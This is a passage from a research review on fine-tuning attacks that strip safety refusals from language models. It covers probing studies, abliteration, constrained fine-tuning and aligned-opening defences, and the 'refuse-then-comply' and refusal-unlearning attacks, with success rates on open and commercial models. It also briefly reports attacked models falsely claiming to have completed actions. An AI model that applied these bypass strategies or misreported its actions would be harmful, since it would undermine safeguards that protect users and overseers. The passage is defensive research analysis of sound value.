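The frozen probe, applied to the hidden states at the end of the request, distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well in the 138 fine-tuned models as in the aligned ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had shifted the hidden states, often by more than half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the two kinds of request remained separable.

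Just before the answer, models whose refusals had weakened retained a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 in models whose refusals had held. The table gives these medians and the paper's main checks.

| What the probe read | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals held | Before answer, refusals weakened | Before answer, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
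| Harmfulness, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, probe fitted again | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

After fine-tuning, the probe scored harmful requests as more harmless than before, while its scores for harmless requests stayed the same. At this position, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when it used the aligned model's threshold. It still ranked harmful and harmless requests largely correctly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Refitting the probe recovered part of the lost separation, so some of the information was still present in a different form.

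Fine-tuning also reduced the separation between requests of different lengths just before the answer, even where refusals held. Length has nothing to do with harm, so fine-tuning evidently disturbs this position in general. But the loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests followed behaviour much more closely. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the harmfulness separation retained was −0.87, where −1 would mean that models with a larger rise always retained less separation.

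The same relationship appeared among individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median position of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. The answered requests were at 0.95 earlier, at the end of the request. The aligned model's own scores poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so the answered requests were not simply borderline cases.

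In the adapter runs that ended with weakened refusals, the internal separation before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 points of an eventual 22. The internal change came first, which is consistent with it causing the change in behaviour but doesn't prove that it did.

### Readable does not mean used

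A property is "decodable" if a probe can read it from the hidden states, whether or not the model relies on it when deciding what to write. The length of a request is also decodable, and it survived fine-tuning almost perfectly at the end of the request, but length is unlikely to be why the model refuses requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

The probe may have learned differences in style as well as content, because its harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, its AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 in the aligned models, and fine-tuning reduced the separation somewhat even at the end of the request. The contrast between the two positions remained, but the near-perfect scores overstate how well the probe would detect harm in general.

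*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model's representation of harm can be reliable for detecting harmful requests but a poor way to control refusals. The paper studied prefilling attacks on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. During the attacks, a monitor reading this representation caught every harmful request and flagged no harmless ones. If the representation also controlled refusals, strengthening it should have made the model refuse only harmful requests. The best settings restored refusals for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

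The strongest reason for caution is that probes can detect the distinction in models that never had safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fitted probes to three base models and to the aligned models built from them. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned ones. Most of the distinction therefore comes from pretraining, so finding it intact after an attack doesn't show that safety training has survived.

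### Different attacks, different side effects

Benign fine-tuning is the mildest way to lose refusals. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three deliberate attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first trained the models to copy harmful answers. The second used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers that the models wrote themselves. The third, often called abliteration, edited the weights to suppress refusals, as Halloran did. All three produced models with nearly the maximum harmfulness score.

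Training the models to copy harmful answers damaged their other abilities the most. Llama's average score on the paper's five core ability tests fell from 68.8 to 50.6 after this training, compared with 65.6 after reinforcement learning and 69.2 after the edit. Qwen's score fell less, from 59.9 to 56.5 after copying, and rose slightly after reinforcement learning.

The attacks also differed in what the models wrote when asked whether a request was harmful. Models attacked with reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse, much as the original models did, but carried them out when asked directly. Models trained to copy harmful answers mostly no longer rated the requests this way. This is weak evidence that they lost the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because fine-tuning can change what a model states without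 removing that distinction.

Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, this instruction reduced the harmfulness of the models trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. Kabir and Tiganj describe the models that copied harmful answers as unresponsive to the instruction, which is fair for Qwen (4.8 to 4.1) but not for Llama (4.9 to 2.5). As a side effect of reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed actions they couldn't perform and invented facts about things that don't exist.

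Halloran's edited models kept most of their general ability. Halloran also tested how well unaligned models could jailbreak other models. The edited models did better than their originals in all 12 comparisons, while those fine-tuned on partly harmful data did worse in six. However, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found drawbacks when it applied the edit for a legitimate purpose, to stop a model from refusing or sanitising legal material. Scores on three general benchmarks moved by at most one point, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by 7.1, and the ASR on harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

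Ordinary training can partly reverse the edit. Halloran fine-tuned the edited models on a general instruction set, and all of them regained some refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar recovery after training on data that contained an estimated 0.1% refusals. So the same kind of data that weakens refusals in an aligned model can strengthen them in a model that almost never refuses.

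### Erased or disconnected?

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an attack erases a model's internal representation of harm or disconnects it from refusal. They run the aligned and attacked models on the same text, copy a hidden state from the aligned model into the attacked one, and check whether refusals return. Probes can't settle this question because they only read hidden states and don't change them.

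Guo and colleagues took a model that had undergone benign fine-tuning and replaced its final-layer state just before the answer with the aligned model's. This restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing over complying. They take this as evidence that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies. But the model computes the first token of its answer almost directly from that state, so copying the state comes close to copying the aligned model's first word, which made a high figure nearly guaranteed.

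The experiment by Lee and colleagues is more informative because it intervened in the middle of the network. They attacked six models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, then replaced one layer's state with the state from the unattacked model at every step of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, refusals returned when the copied state came from about halfway up. The layers above still carried all the changes from the attack but could turn the copied state into a refusal, so much of the mechanism for refusing had survived. When the team froze the lower 18 layers and repeated the attack, refusals still fell to nearly zero, but the copied state now had to come from layer 27 or 28 to restore them, so an attacker does not have to disrupt refusal at one particular place in the network.

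The small amount of training needed to restore refusals also suggests that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues brought the ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples after benign fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples can't teach that distinction across many subjects, so the model must already have had most of it. The team tested general ability afterwards, but those tests wouldn't show whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests. They also found that prefilling "I'm sorry" lowers the ASR, but this is weaker evidence because a refusal prefix makes even a base model look safe.

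Disconnection is the better description of benign fine-tuning, and probably of harmful fine-tuning too, though the evidence there is more mixed. The frozen probes of Lee and colleagues mostly still ranked requests correctly, with AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, but the original threshold classified no more than 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. The attacks mainly damage the link that safety training added between a distinction the model learned in pretraining and the first words of a refusal. Nobody has yet shown how that link works in an aligned model, or whether the drift just before the answer breaks it or only happens alongside the break.

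## Can fine-tuning attacks be stopped by protecting the opening of the answer?

Protecting the opening of the answer stops many fine-tuning attacks, because many of them mainly change how the answer begins. A provider can do this during training, by keeping the fine-tuned model's first few tokens close to those of the original aligned model, or afterwards, by having the original model begin every answer. Both methods work well against attacks that remove the opening refusal, but they fail against the refuse-then-comply attack, which keeps the refusal and puts the harmful content after it. An attacker who holds the weights can also leave out both defences.

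### A brake on the first five tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning applies the same rule to every target token, wherever it comes in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed an objective that pushes less and less on a token as its probability rises above the value the aligned model gave it. For a request x and a target answer a₁ to aₙ, training minimises

Σₜ −(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log Rₜ), where Rₜ = pθ(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) / p_aligned(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

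The ratio Rₜ is the probability that the model in training gives the target token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives it. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when the token has become ten times as probable. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter βₜ controls the strength of the constraint at position t. Qi, Panda and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for later tokens.

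The gradient shows what β does. At each position it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ)

At the start the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. When a target token is ten times as probable as in the aligned model, the weight is 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. If a token becomes less probable than in the aligned model, the weight rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training raises the token's probability more strongly.

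Because the constraint depends on the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the aligned model, it is strongest on openings that the aligned model almost never uses. Suppose the third token of a harmful answer had a probability of 0.001. If that rises tenfold, to 0.01, the weight on the token's training update falls to a fiftieth of its usual value. A harmless token that started at 0.3 can become at most 3.3 times as probable, which leaves the weight at about 0.17. The weight never reaches zero, so the objective slows the model's drift but doesn't prevent it.

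As β approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary fine-tuning, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. When β is very large, the loss at a position is close to 2 × max(log p_aligned − log pθ, 0), which is zero when the target token is at least as probable as it was under the aligned model. Qi, Panda and colleagues prove that if every token can occur as a target at that position, this loss is zero only when the model's probabilities match the aligned model's. For the loss to be zero, no token can lose probability, and since probabilities add up to 1, none can gain any either.

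### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi, Panda and colleagues tried the objective on three attacks and three ordinary tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, every rate was below 2%.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
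| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient character | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint prevented most of the damage from all three attacks, though an attack success rate of 8% to 11% is still well above the starting point. On Gemma, fine-tuning on the ordinary tasks did almost no harm even without the constraint, so there was little to prevent.

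The constraint had little effect on most scores for those tasks. Llama-2's score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 for summaries and from 99.1 to 98.5 for database queries, both measured by word overlap with a reference answer. Gemma's scores moved by less than a point on all three tasks. Qi, Panda and colleagues call the results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, which is fair except for maths on Llama-2. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's maths accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement.

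### How much of the credit belongs to the constraint

The constrained runs in the table also had a gentler start than the ordinary runs, with a learning rate that rose gradually over the first ten steps. They needed it. The weight is 1 everywhere at the beginning, so the first updates are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a handful of those is enough to undo safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama-2:

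| Training data | Neither | Gentle start only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient character | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

The constraint is essential against deliberate attacks, and in two of the three cases the gentle start is needed as well. For the summaries, the gentle start alone provides nearly all of the benefit.

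A further experiment tested whether the constraint has to be strongest at the opening. With β at 0.1 for every position, the harmful examples still produced an ASR of 86.2%. With β at 2 everywhere, the ASR was 0.5%, but maths accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below its level before any fine-tuning. A uniform β of 0.5 was a better compromise than the paper's argument might suggest, with an ASR of 7.2% on the harmful examples, but the ASR was higher for the obedient character (17.1%) and the backdoor (24.3%), and maths accuracy was 34.8%. Of the settings tried, concentrating the constraint on five tokens gave the best balance. Constraining only the later tokens would test more directly whether the opening is special.

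The low ASR shows that the model seldom starts a harmful answer by itself. The model may still have become more willing to continue one, since it trains almost freely on harmful text from the sixth token on.

Kazdan and colleagues later applied the same kind of constraint to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It lowered the ASR from 47% to 6% for ordinary instruction data and from 73% to 7% for the obedient character, both slightly below the original model's 8.7%. An attack that trains the model to begin every answer by agreeing still reached 24%, compared with 56% without the constraint. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) still uses the method as one of its baselines, with the original settings.

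### Letting the original model begin the answer

Kazdan and colleagues also proposed a defence that leaves training unchanged and acts when the model answers. In their aligned-model defence, the original model writes the first several tokens and the fine-tuned model continues from there. If the original model opens with a refusal, the fine-tuned model has to continue from it. The defence relies on the tendency of models to continue an answer the way it began, which prefilling attacks also exploit.

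The aligned-model defence reduced the ASR by 71% on average against the two attacks that use harmless-looking data to remove the opening refusal. This is a relative reduction, so an ASR of 50% would fall to 14.5%. The table gives the ASR with and without the defence after training on 5,000 examples.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing openings | 56% → 10% | 37% → 14% | 79% → 27% |
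| Obedient character | 73% → 14% | 49% → 17% | 69% → 21% |
| Ordinary instruction data | 47% → 14% | 34% → 12% | 60% → 19% |
| Openly harmful data | 96% → 72% | 98% → 77% | 98% → 84% |

When the training data were openly harmful, the relative reduction averaged only about 20%. A provider's data filter may catch such a dataset before training, as OpenAI's did, but if the filter missed it, the aligned-model defence would give little protection.

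Kazdan and colleagues compared the defence with Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies the finished answer and can block all of it. They describe the two as comparable, with the aligned-model defence better on some attacks, but the results depend heavily on the attack. The aligned-model defence had a lower ASR against agreeing openings on all three models, most clearly on Mistral (27% compared with 74% under Llama Guard). Llama Guard did better against the obedient character on all three. With openly harmful data, Llama Guard also did better on Gemma (47% compared with 77%) and Mistral (58% compared with 84%), but worse on Llama (82% compared with 72%).

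### What the attacks leave unchanged

A simple decomposition explains why a borrowed opening helps so much in some cases and so little in others. The chance of a harmful answer to a harmful request is

P(harm) = P(refusal) × P(harm | refusal) + P(no refusal) × P(harm | no refusal)

where "refusal" means that the answer opens with one. An attack can raise the total by making refusals rarer, or by making harm more likely after a given opening. To separate these effects, Kazdan and colleagues counted how often each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct opened with a refusal. They then prefilled either a refusal or an agreeing phrase and measured how often the rest of the answer was harmful.

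| Model | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained on agreeing openings | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained as an obedient character | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% |
| Trained on openly harmful data | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% |

The two attacks with harmless-looking data made the model refuse far less often and changed almost nothing else. They did not need to change the rest of the answer, because even the original model gave a harmful answer 87% of the time once it had agreed. Kazdan and colleagues call such attacks shallow, by analogy with shallow alignment. Training on openly harmful data also changed what followed a refusal, and the model usually went on to give a harmful answer anyway.

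The aligned-model defence works about as well as these figures predict. If it restores the original refusal rate of 90.7% and leaves the other two probabilities as they were after the attack, the formula gives an ASR of 11% for agreeing openings (10% measured), 13% for the obedient character (14% measured) and 80% for openly harmful data (72% measured). In the first two cases, most of the remaining ASR comes from the original model's failures to refuse, so using a better-aligned model for the opening should lower it further.

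The match is good but not exact, partly because one prefilled phrase stands in for every possible refusal or agreement. For the undefended model trained on agreeing openings, the same calculation gives about 75%, but the measured ASR was 56%. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague or harmless reply, and the prefilled phrase makes such replies less likely.

Differences between the experiments may explain why the results on openly harmful data differ from those of Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose constraint held Llama-2 to 4.6% after training on harmful examples. The experiments used different models and different amounts of data (100 examples compared with 5,000), and the defences act at different times. The aligned-model defence supplies a safe opening after harmful training has already changed the model throughout, while the constraint limits the changes during training. Because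 the model uses the same weights for every position in the answer, constraining the opening may also limit what it learns about the rest.

The constraint is less certain to hold against much larger amounts of harmful data. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested defences on Qwen and Llama models with harmful examples making up half of the training data. Most regularisation-based defences, which penalise some form of drift from the aligned model, let harm rise well above the aligned model's level. The token-wise constraint belongs to this broad family, so it may also do poorly, but the finding doesn't settle that.

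### What honest customers would pay

The constrained objective needs no additional safety data and adds no computation when the model answers. Training requires the probability that the aligned model gives to each target token. The provider can compute these probabilities once and store them, because neither the aligned model nor the customer's examples change. The main drawback is that the fine-tuned model fits the customer's data less well, and this effect should be largest for tasks that depend on an unusual opening.

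The aligned-model defence, by contrast, leaves training untouched, so a provider could add it to models that customers have already trained. However, it needs a second model for every answer. With adapter tuning this may add little overhead, because the original model is the same set of weights with the adapter switched off. A bigger problem is that customers lose control of the first several tokens. Someone who trains a model to sort emails into categories wants an answer of one or two words, and the original model would write all of it, so the training would have no effect. A provider could avoid this by using the original model's opening only when it is a refusal, if the provider can recognise refusals reliably.

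Both methods also preserve refusals that a legitimate customer wants to remove. For example, a model fine-tuned to summarise evidence of violent crime for a court would still tend to begin its answers with a refusal, as the original model did.

Kazdan and colleagues don't present the aligned-model defence as complete protection. It can be no better than the original model, and if a jailbreak makes the original model open by agreeing, the fine-tuned model receives that opening. The defence also depends on the original model understanding the request, so the team reported no result for an attack that teaches the fine-tuned model to communicate in a cipher the original model can't read.

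### Why the provider has to stay in control

Each defence is a step in a procedure, and it works only if the person running the procedure carries it out. The constraint is part of the objective that the trainer chooses to minimise. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed it for fine-tuning services such as OpenAI's, where the provider runs the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can minimise the ordinary sum instead. Training a model with the constraint before release doesn't help either, because the constraint isn't part of the finished weights and doesn't restrict later training.

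The aligned-model defence is also a rule about which model writes which tokens, so anyone who downloads the weights can bypass it by running the fine-tuned model alone from the first token. Even a provider that keeps the weights private has to control prefilling, because any opening the customer supplies replaces the protected one.

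## What if the model refuses first and then complies?

Protecting the opening of an answer doesn't help if the model refuses first and then complies, because the opening is already a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues built an attack that produces such answers, and they call the strategy "refuse-then-comply" in the version of their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The attack uses no harmful training data and teaches the model that it can continue an answer after a refusal.

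### Raising the other term

The formula splits P(harm) into harm after a refusal and harm after any other opening. Older attacks with harmless-looking data lower P(refusal), while the refuse-then-comply attack leaves refusals nearly as common as before and raises P(harm | refusal), which is close to zero in a well-aligned model. Kazdan and colleagues measured each quantity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The fourth row of the table applies the formula to the first three.

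| | Original model | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal | 90.67% | 85.67% |
| Harmful after a refusal | 3.67% | 65% |
| Harmful after no refusal | 87% | 87.3% |
| Harmful overall, by the formula | 11.4% | 68.2% |
| Harmful overall, measured | 8.7% | 56% |

For the attacked model, adding the harmful answers that follow a refusal to those that don't gives

0.65 × 0.8567 + 0.873 × 0.1433 = 0.557 + 0.125 = 0.682

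By the formula, about 70% of the original model's harmful answers come from the few cases where it doesn't refuse first. After the attack, more than 80% of the model's harmful answers follow a refusal.

Refusals became slightly rarer, but this explains little of the increase. The formula would give 15.6% if only the refusal rate had changed, falling to 85.67%, and 67% if only P(harm | refusal) had changed.

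Training on openly harmful data also makes refusals unreliable, but a provider's filter may catch such data. The refuse-then-comply attack uses harmless data and still has most of the same effect on the later part of the answer (65% compared with 78%).

### Why the formula gives 68% and the test 56%

The formula is an identity, so it would hold exactly if all its inputs described the same answers. It is off by 12 percentage points because Kazdan and colleagues measured the two conditional rates on answers with forced (prefilled) openings, whereas the overall rate of 56% comes from answers whose openings the model wrote itself.

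Prefilling the start of a reply probably makes both conditional rates too high. The prefilled refusal is a stock phrase, and Kazdan and colleagues suggest that formulaic refusals suit the attack particularly well. The model's own refusals may vary more, and the model may still refuse after some of them. A prefilled agreement also makes vague replies less likely.

The answers without forced openings are enough to show that the attack works as intended. The attacked model's measured rate of harmful answers was 56%, but only 14.3% of its answers opened without a refusal. Even if all of those were harmful, the remaining 41.7 percentage points must have come from answers that opened with a refusal, which means 49% of such answers were harmful. If none of the answers without a refusal was harmful, the figure would be 65%. The true rate therefore lies between 49% and 65%, apart from sampling error.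 The same reasoning gives a maximum of 9.6% for the original model, so the attack made harm after a refusal at least five times as common.

A different model provides further evidence, again without forced openings. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful programming examples, then sorted 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal.

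| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusal turned into harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Every request had a refusal probability of at least 0.3, yet 83 of the 110 answers turned harmful. Even in the group where a refusal was almost certain, more than two thirds of the answers did. The groups are too small to show whether a more probable refusal is more reliable.

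This was ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the refuse-then-comply pattern can arise even when the attacker isn't aiming for it. The result differs from that of Kazdan and colleagues, who found that only 3.7% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers still opened with a refusal after training on openly harmful data. Tian and colleagues used 300 examples instead of 5,000, and a lighter attack may leave more of the opening refusals intact, but the models and data differed too.

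Whether the Qwen model opens with a refusal still affects whether it complies. Before any fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues altered its internal states to make an opening refusal less likely, and the attack success rate (ASR) on 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%. The same model can therefore fail either by losing the opening refusal or by refusing first and then giving a harmful answer.

### What happens when a defence protects the opening

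The aligned-model defence, in which the original model writes the start of each answer, restores P(refusal), but this helps little when P(refusal) was never low. In an earlier draft of the paper, Kazdan and colleagues also tested an idealised version that adds a stock refusal to the start of every answer to a harmful request. No provider could do this, because it would need a perfect detector of harmful requests, but the test shows the most that a guaranteed refusal could achieve. The last column gives the highest ASR that any older attack using harmless-looking or ordinary data reached under the aligned-model defence.

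| Model | No defence | Original model writes the opening | Stock refusal | Best older attack, original model writes the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56% | 48% | 65% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 35% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66% | 60% | 74% | 27% |

The aligned-model defence lowered the ASR by 9% to 17% in relative terms, compared with an average of 71% for the two older attacks that remove the opening refusal. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so no single drop in the table is conclusive, although the ASR fell in all three cases. On Llama and Mistral, the guaranteed refusal raised the ASR. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this to the refusal's fixed wording, which reliably provides the kind of opening that the attack exploits.

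Constraining the first few tokens during training didn't help either. With the constraint, the attack succeeded 59% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is indistinguishable from the 56% without it.

Without a defence, training the model as an obedient character, which also uses harmless-looking data, produced a higher ASR than the refuse-then-comply attack on all three models. The refuse-then-comply attack has the higher ASR only when a defence protects the opening of the response. A comparison of undefended models would therefore rank it below attacks that are much easier to stop.

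### Larger models and commercial ones

The attack worked on every size of model that Kazdan and colleagues tried.

| Model | No defence | Original model writes the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 family, 1B | 24% | 21% |
| Llama 3 family, 3B | 36% | 37% |
| Llama 3 family, 8B | 56% | 48% |
| Llama 3 family, 70B | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 32% | 31% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 28% | 26% |

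Kazdan and colleagues report that the ASR generally rises with size for Llama and stays roughly constant for Gemma. The rise for Llama stops at 8 billion parameters, and the four Llama models come from different releases, so they may differ in safety training as well as size. Seven models are too few to predict how well the attack would work at a larger scale. But there is no sign that size alone protects a model, or that the aligned-model defence works better on a bigger one.

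The two commercial results are higher than most of these. The ASR rose from 8.6% to 57% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 1.3% to 72% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which the team fine-tuned through Amazon's cloud service. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary data gave an ASR of 4.3%, so the increase came from the attack and not from fine-tuning as such. For Claude 3 Haiku, the only comparison is with the original model.

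Both models date from 2024. The team ran the experiments by the first half of 2025 and told both companies about the vulnerability before publication. The figures show what the two services allowed at the time. The models and the checks around them have since changed, so the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in late 2026 may respond differently.

### A similar effect in 16 models

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, found much the same weakness in a wider range of models. Their method, which they call "refusal unlearning", fine-tunes a model on harmless data to separate the refusal prefix from the refusal that normally follows it. They applied it to 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-oss families, and to three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano.

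After this training, the models opened their answers with a refusal prefix and often went on to give harmful content. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, Llama-3.1-8B opened every answer this way, so P(refusal) is 1, the second term of the formula disappears, and the ASR equals P(harm | refusal). It was 66%, with no forced openings. This is close to the 65% from Kazdan and colleagues, but such close agreement is probably luck, since the two teams used different versions of Llama, different requests and different judges.

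Testing more models makes the result more convincing, but it also shows how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does by itself. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned each open-weight model on the same harmless data without the refusal prefixes. They report the share of safe answers on HEx-PHI, converted to ASR in the table.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Refusal unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 20.6% | 60.6% |
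| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 6.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 32.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 7.9% | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.9% | 34.2% | 54.2% |
| Average of all 13 open-weight models | 9.2% | 31.6% | 56.6% |

Refusal unlearning produced more harmful answers than plain fine-tuning on all 13 models. Guo and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning can't account for the effect, and they are clearly right about Gemma-2-9B. On average, though, plain fine-tuning caused nearly half of the increase (22 of 47 points), and most of it for the Qwen3 reasoning model. The paper illustrates its argument with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models where the contrast is greatest.

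On a second benchmark, Sorry-Bench, plain fine-tuning (the control) did at least as much damage as refusal unlearning in five of the 13 models. For example, 36% of Qwen2-7B's answers were safe after plain fine-tuning, compared with 48% after refusal unlearning. Sorry-Bench covers 44 categories of unsafe request and has its own judge, so either the requests or the judge could explain why its results differ from those on the first benchmark. How much refusal unlearning adds to the effect of plain fine-tuning depends on the model and the test.

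The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, hardly changed on HEx-PHI (66.7% before, 67.3% after) because it had little safety alignment to lose. On Sorry-Bench it became safer, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the method weakened safety in every model.

Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 3.0% to 47.9% on HEx-PHI. Guo and colleagues trained the commercial models on the full harmless dataset, not the 1,000-example subset, and compared them only with the original models. Ordinary data alone can weaken a commercial model, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the refusal prefixes. On some open-weight models, adapter tuning was too weak to change refusals, so Guo and colleagues switched to full fine-tuning, which commercial services generally don't offer. Still, the Gemini result means that a provider can't rely on withholding full fine-tuning for protection.

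The ASR here is hard to interpret for two further reasons. Llama Guard 4 judged the HEx-PHI answers, and Kazdan and colleagues suspect that an earlier Llama Guard misclassified harmful answers as safe when they opened with a refusal. If Llama Guard 4 does the same, the true rates are higher than those in the table. But refusal unlearning also damaged some models' general ability, particularly on harder tasks such as mathematical reasoning, so their harmful answers may be less useful to a criminal.

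### Are refusals memorised sequences?

To explain their results, Guo and colleagues suggest that safety alignment may rely heavily on memorised sequences of tokens rather than on reasoning about the request. On this view, a model has learned "I'm sorry" and the rest of the refusal as a more or less fixed string, so training that breaks the string on harmless requests will also break it on harmful ones.

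They support this with a theorem about the model's hidden state after it has read a request x and a refusal prefix r. They assume that the state is a weighted sum of two parts:

h(x, r) = ρ h_r(r) + (1 − ρ) h_n(x)

The first part depends only on the prefix and the second only on the request. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the prefix. Now suppose that one step of training on a harmless request changes this state by Δh_harmless, and that the same step changes the corresponding state for a harmful request by Δh_harmful. With a smoothness condition, the theorem gives

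‖Δh_harmful − Δh_harmless‖ ≤ K (1 − ρ)

where K depends on the learning rate, the gradients and how far apart the two requests are. The stronger the prefix, the more alike the two changes must be. At ρ = 1 they are identical, because the request no longer has any influence on the state.

This explains how harmless training could carry over to harmful requests, but not why the result should be a harmful answer. The theorem shows only that two changes are similar, covers a single training step, and assumes the split into two parts. The extreme case is also odd, because a model whose state contained nothing about the request could refuse it but couldn't then answer it. Real models do answer, so they evidently keep that information.

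In the most informative experiment, a control, Guo and colleagues repeated the training with openings that had nothing to do with refusing. The models lost less of their safety, and the difference was most noticeable in Gemma-2-2B. A strange opening alone is therefore not enough to explain the effect, and the link between the prefix and the refusal seems to matter.

Even where plain fine-tuning and refusal unlearning produce similar numbers of harmful answers, they do so in different ways. Plain fine-tuning mainly made refusals rarer (a lower P(refusal) in the formula), especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal unlearning kept the refusal prefix but changed what came next, which raises P(harm | refusal).

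Guo and colleagues also tried to produce the effect by putting one to ten examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and saw no loss of safety. They suspect that refusals are hard-coded in particular parameters. The result is consistent with that idea, but also with any other explanation in which safety training is too strong for a few examples to override.

None of these controls tests memorisation itself. Training could instead teach the model a general habit of going on to answer after a refusal, which it then applies to harmful requests. The controls would give the same results in that case, because neither unrelated phrases nor plain fine-tuning would teach the habit, and a handful of examples in a prompt might be too few. One could distinguish the two explanations by testing the attacked model on refusals worded unlike any in its training. The model should stop at these refusals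 if it has only lost some memorised strings, but go on to answer if it has learned a general habit.

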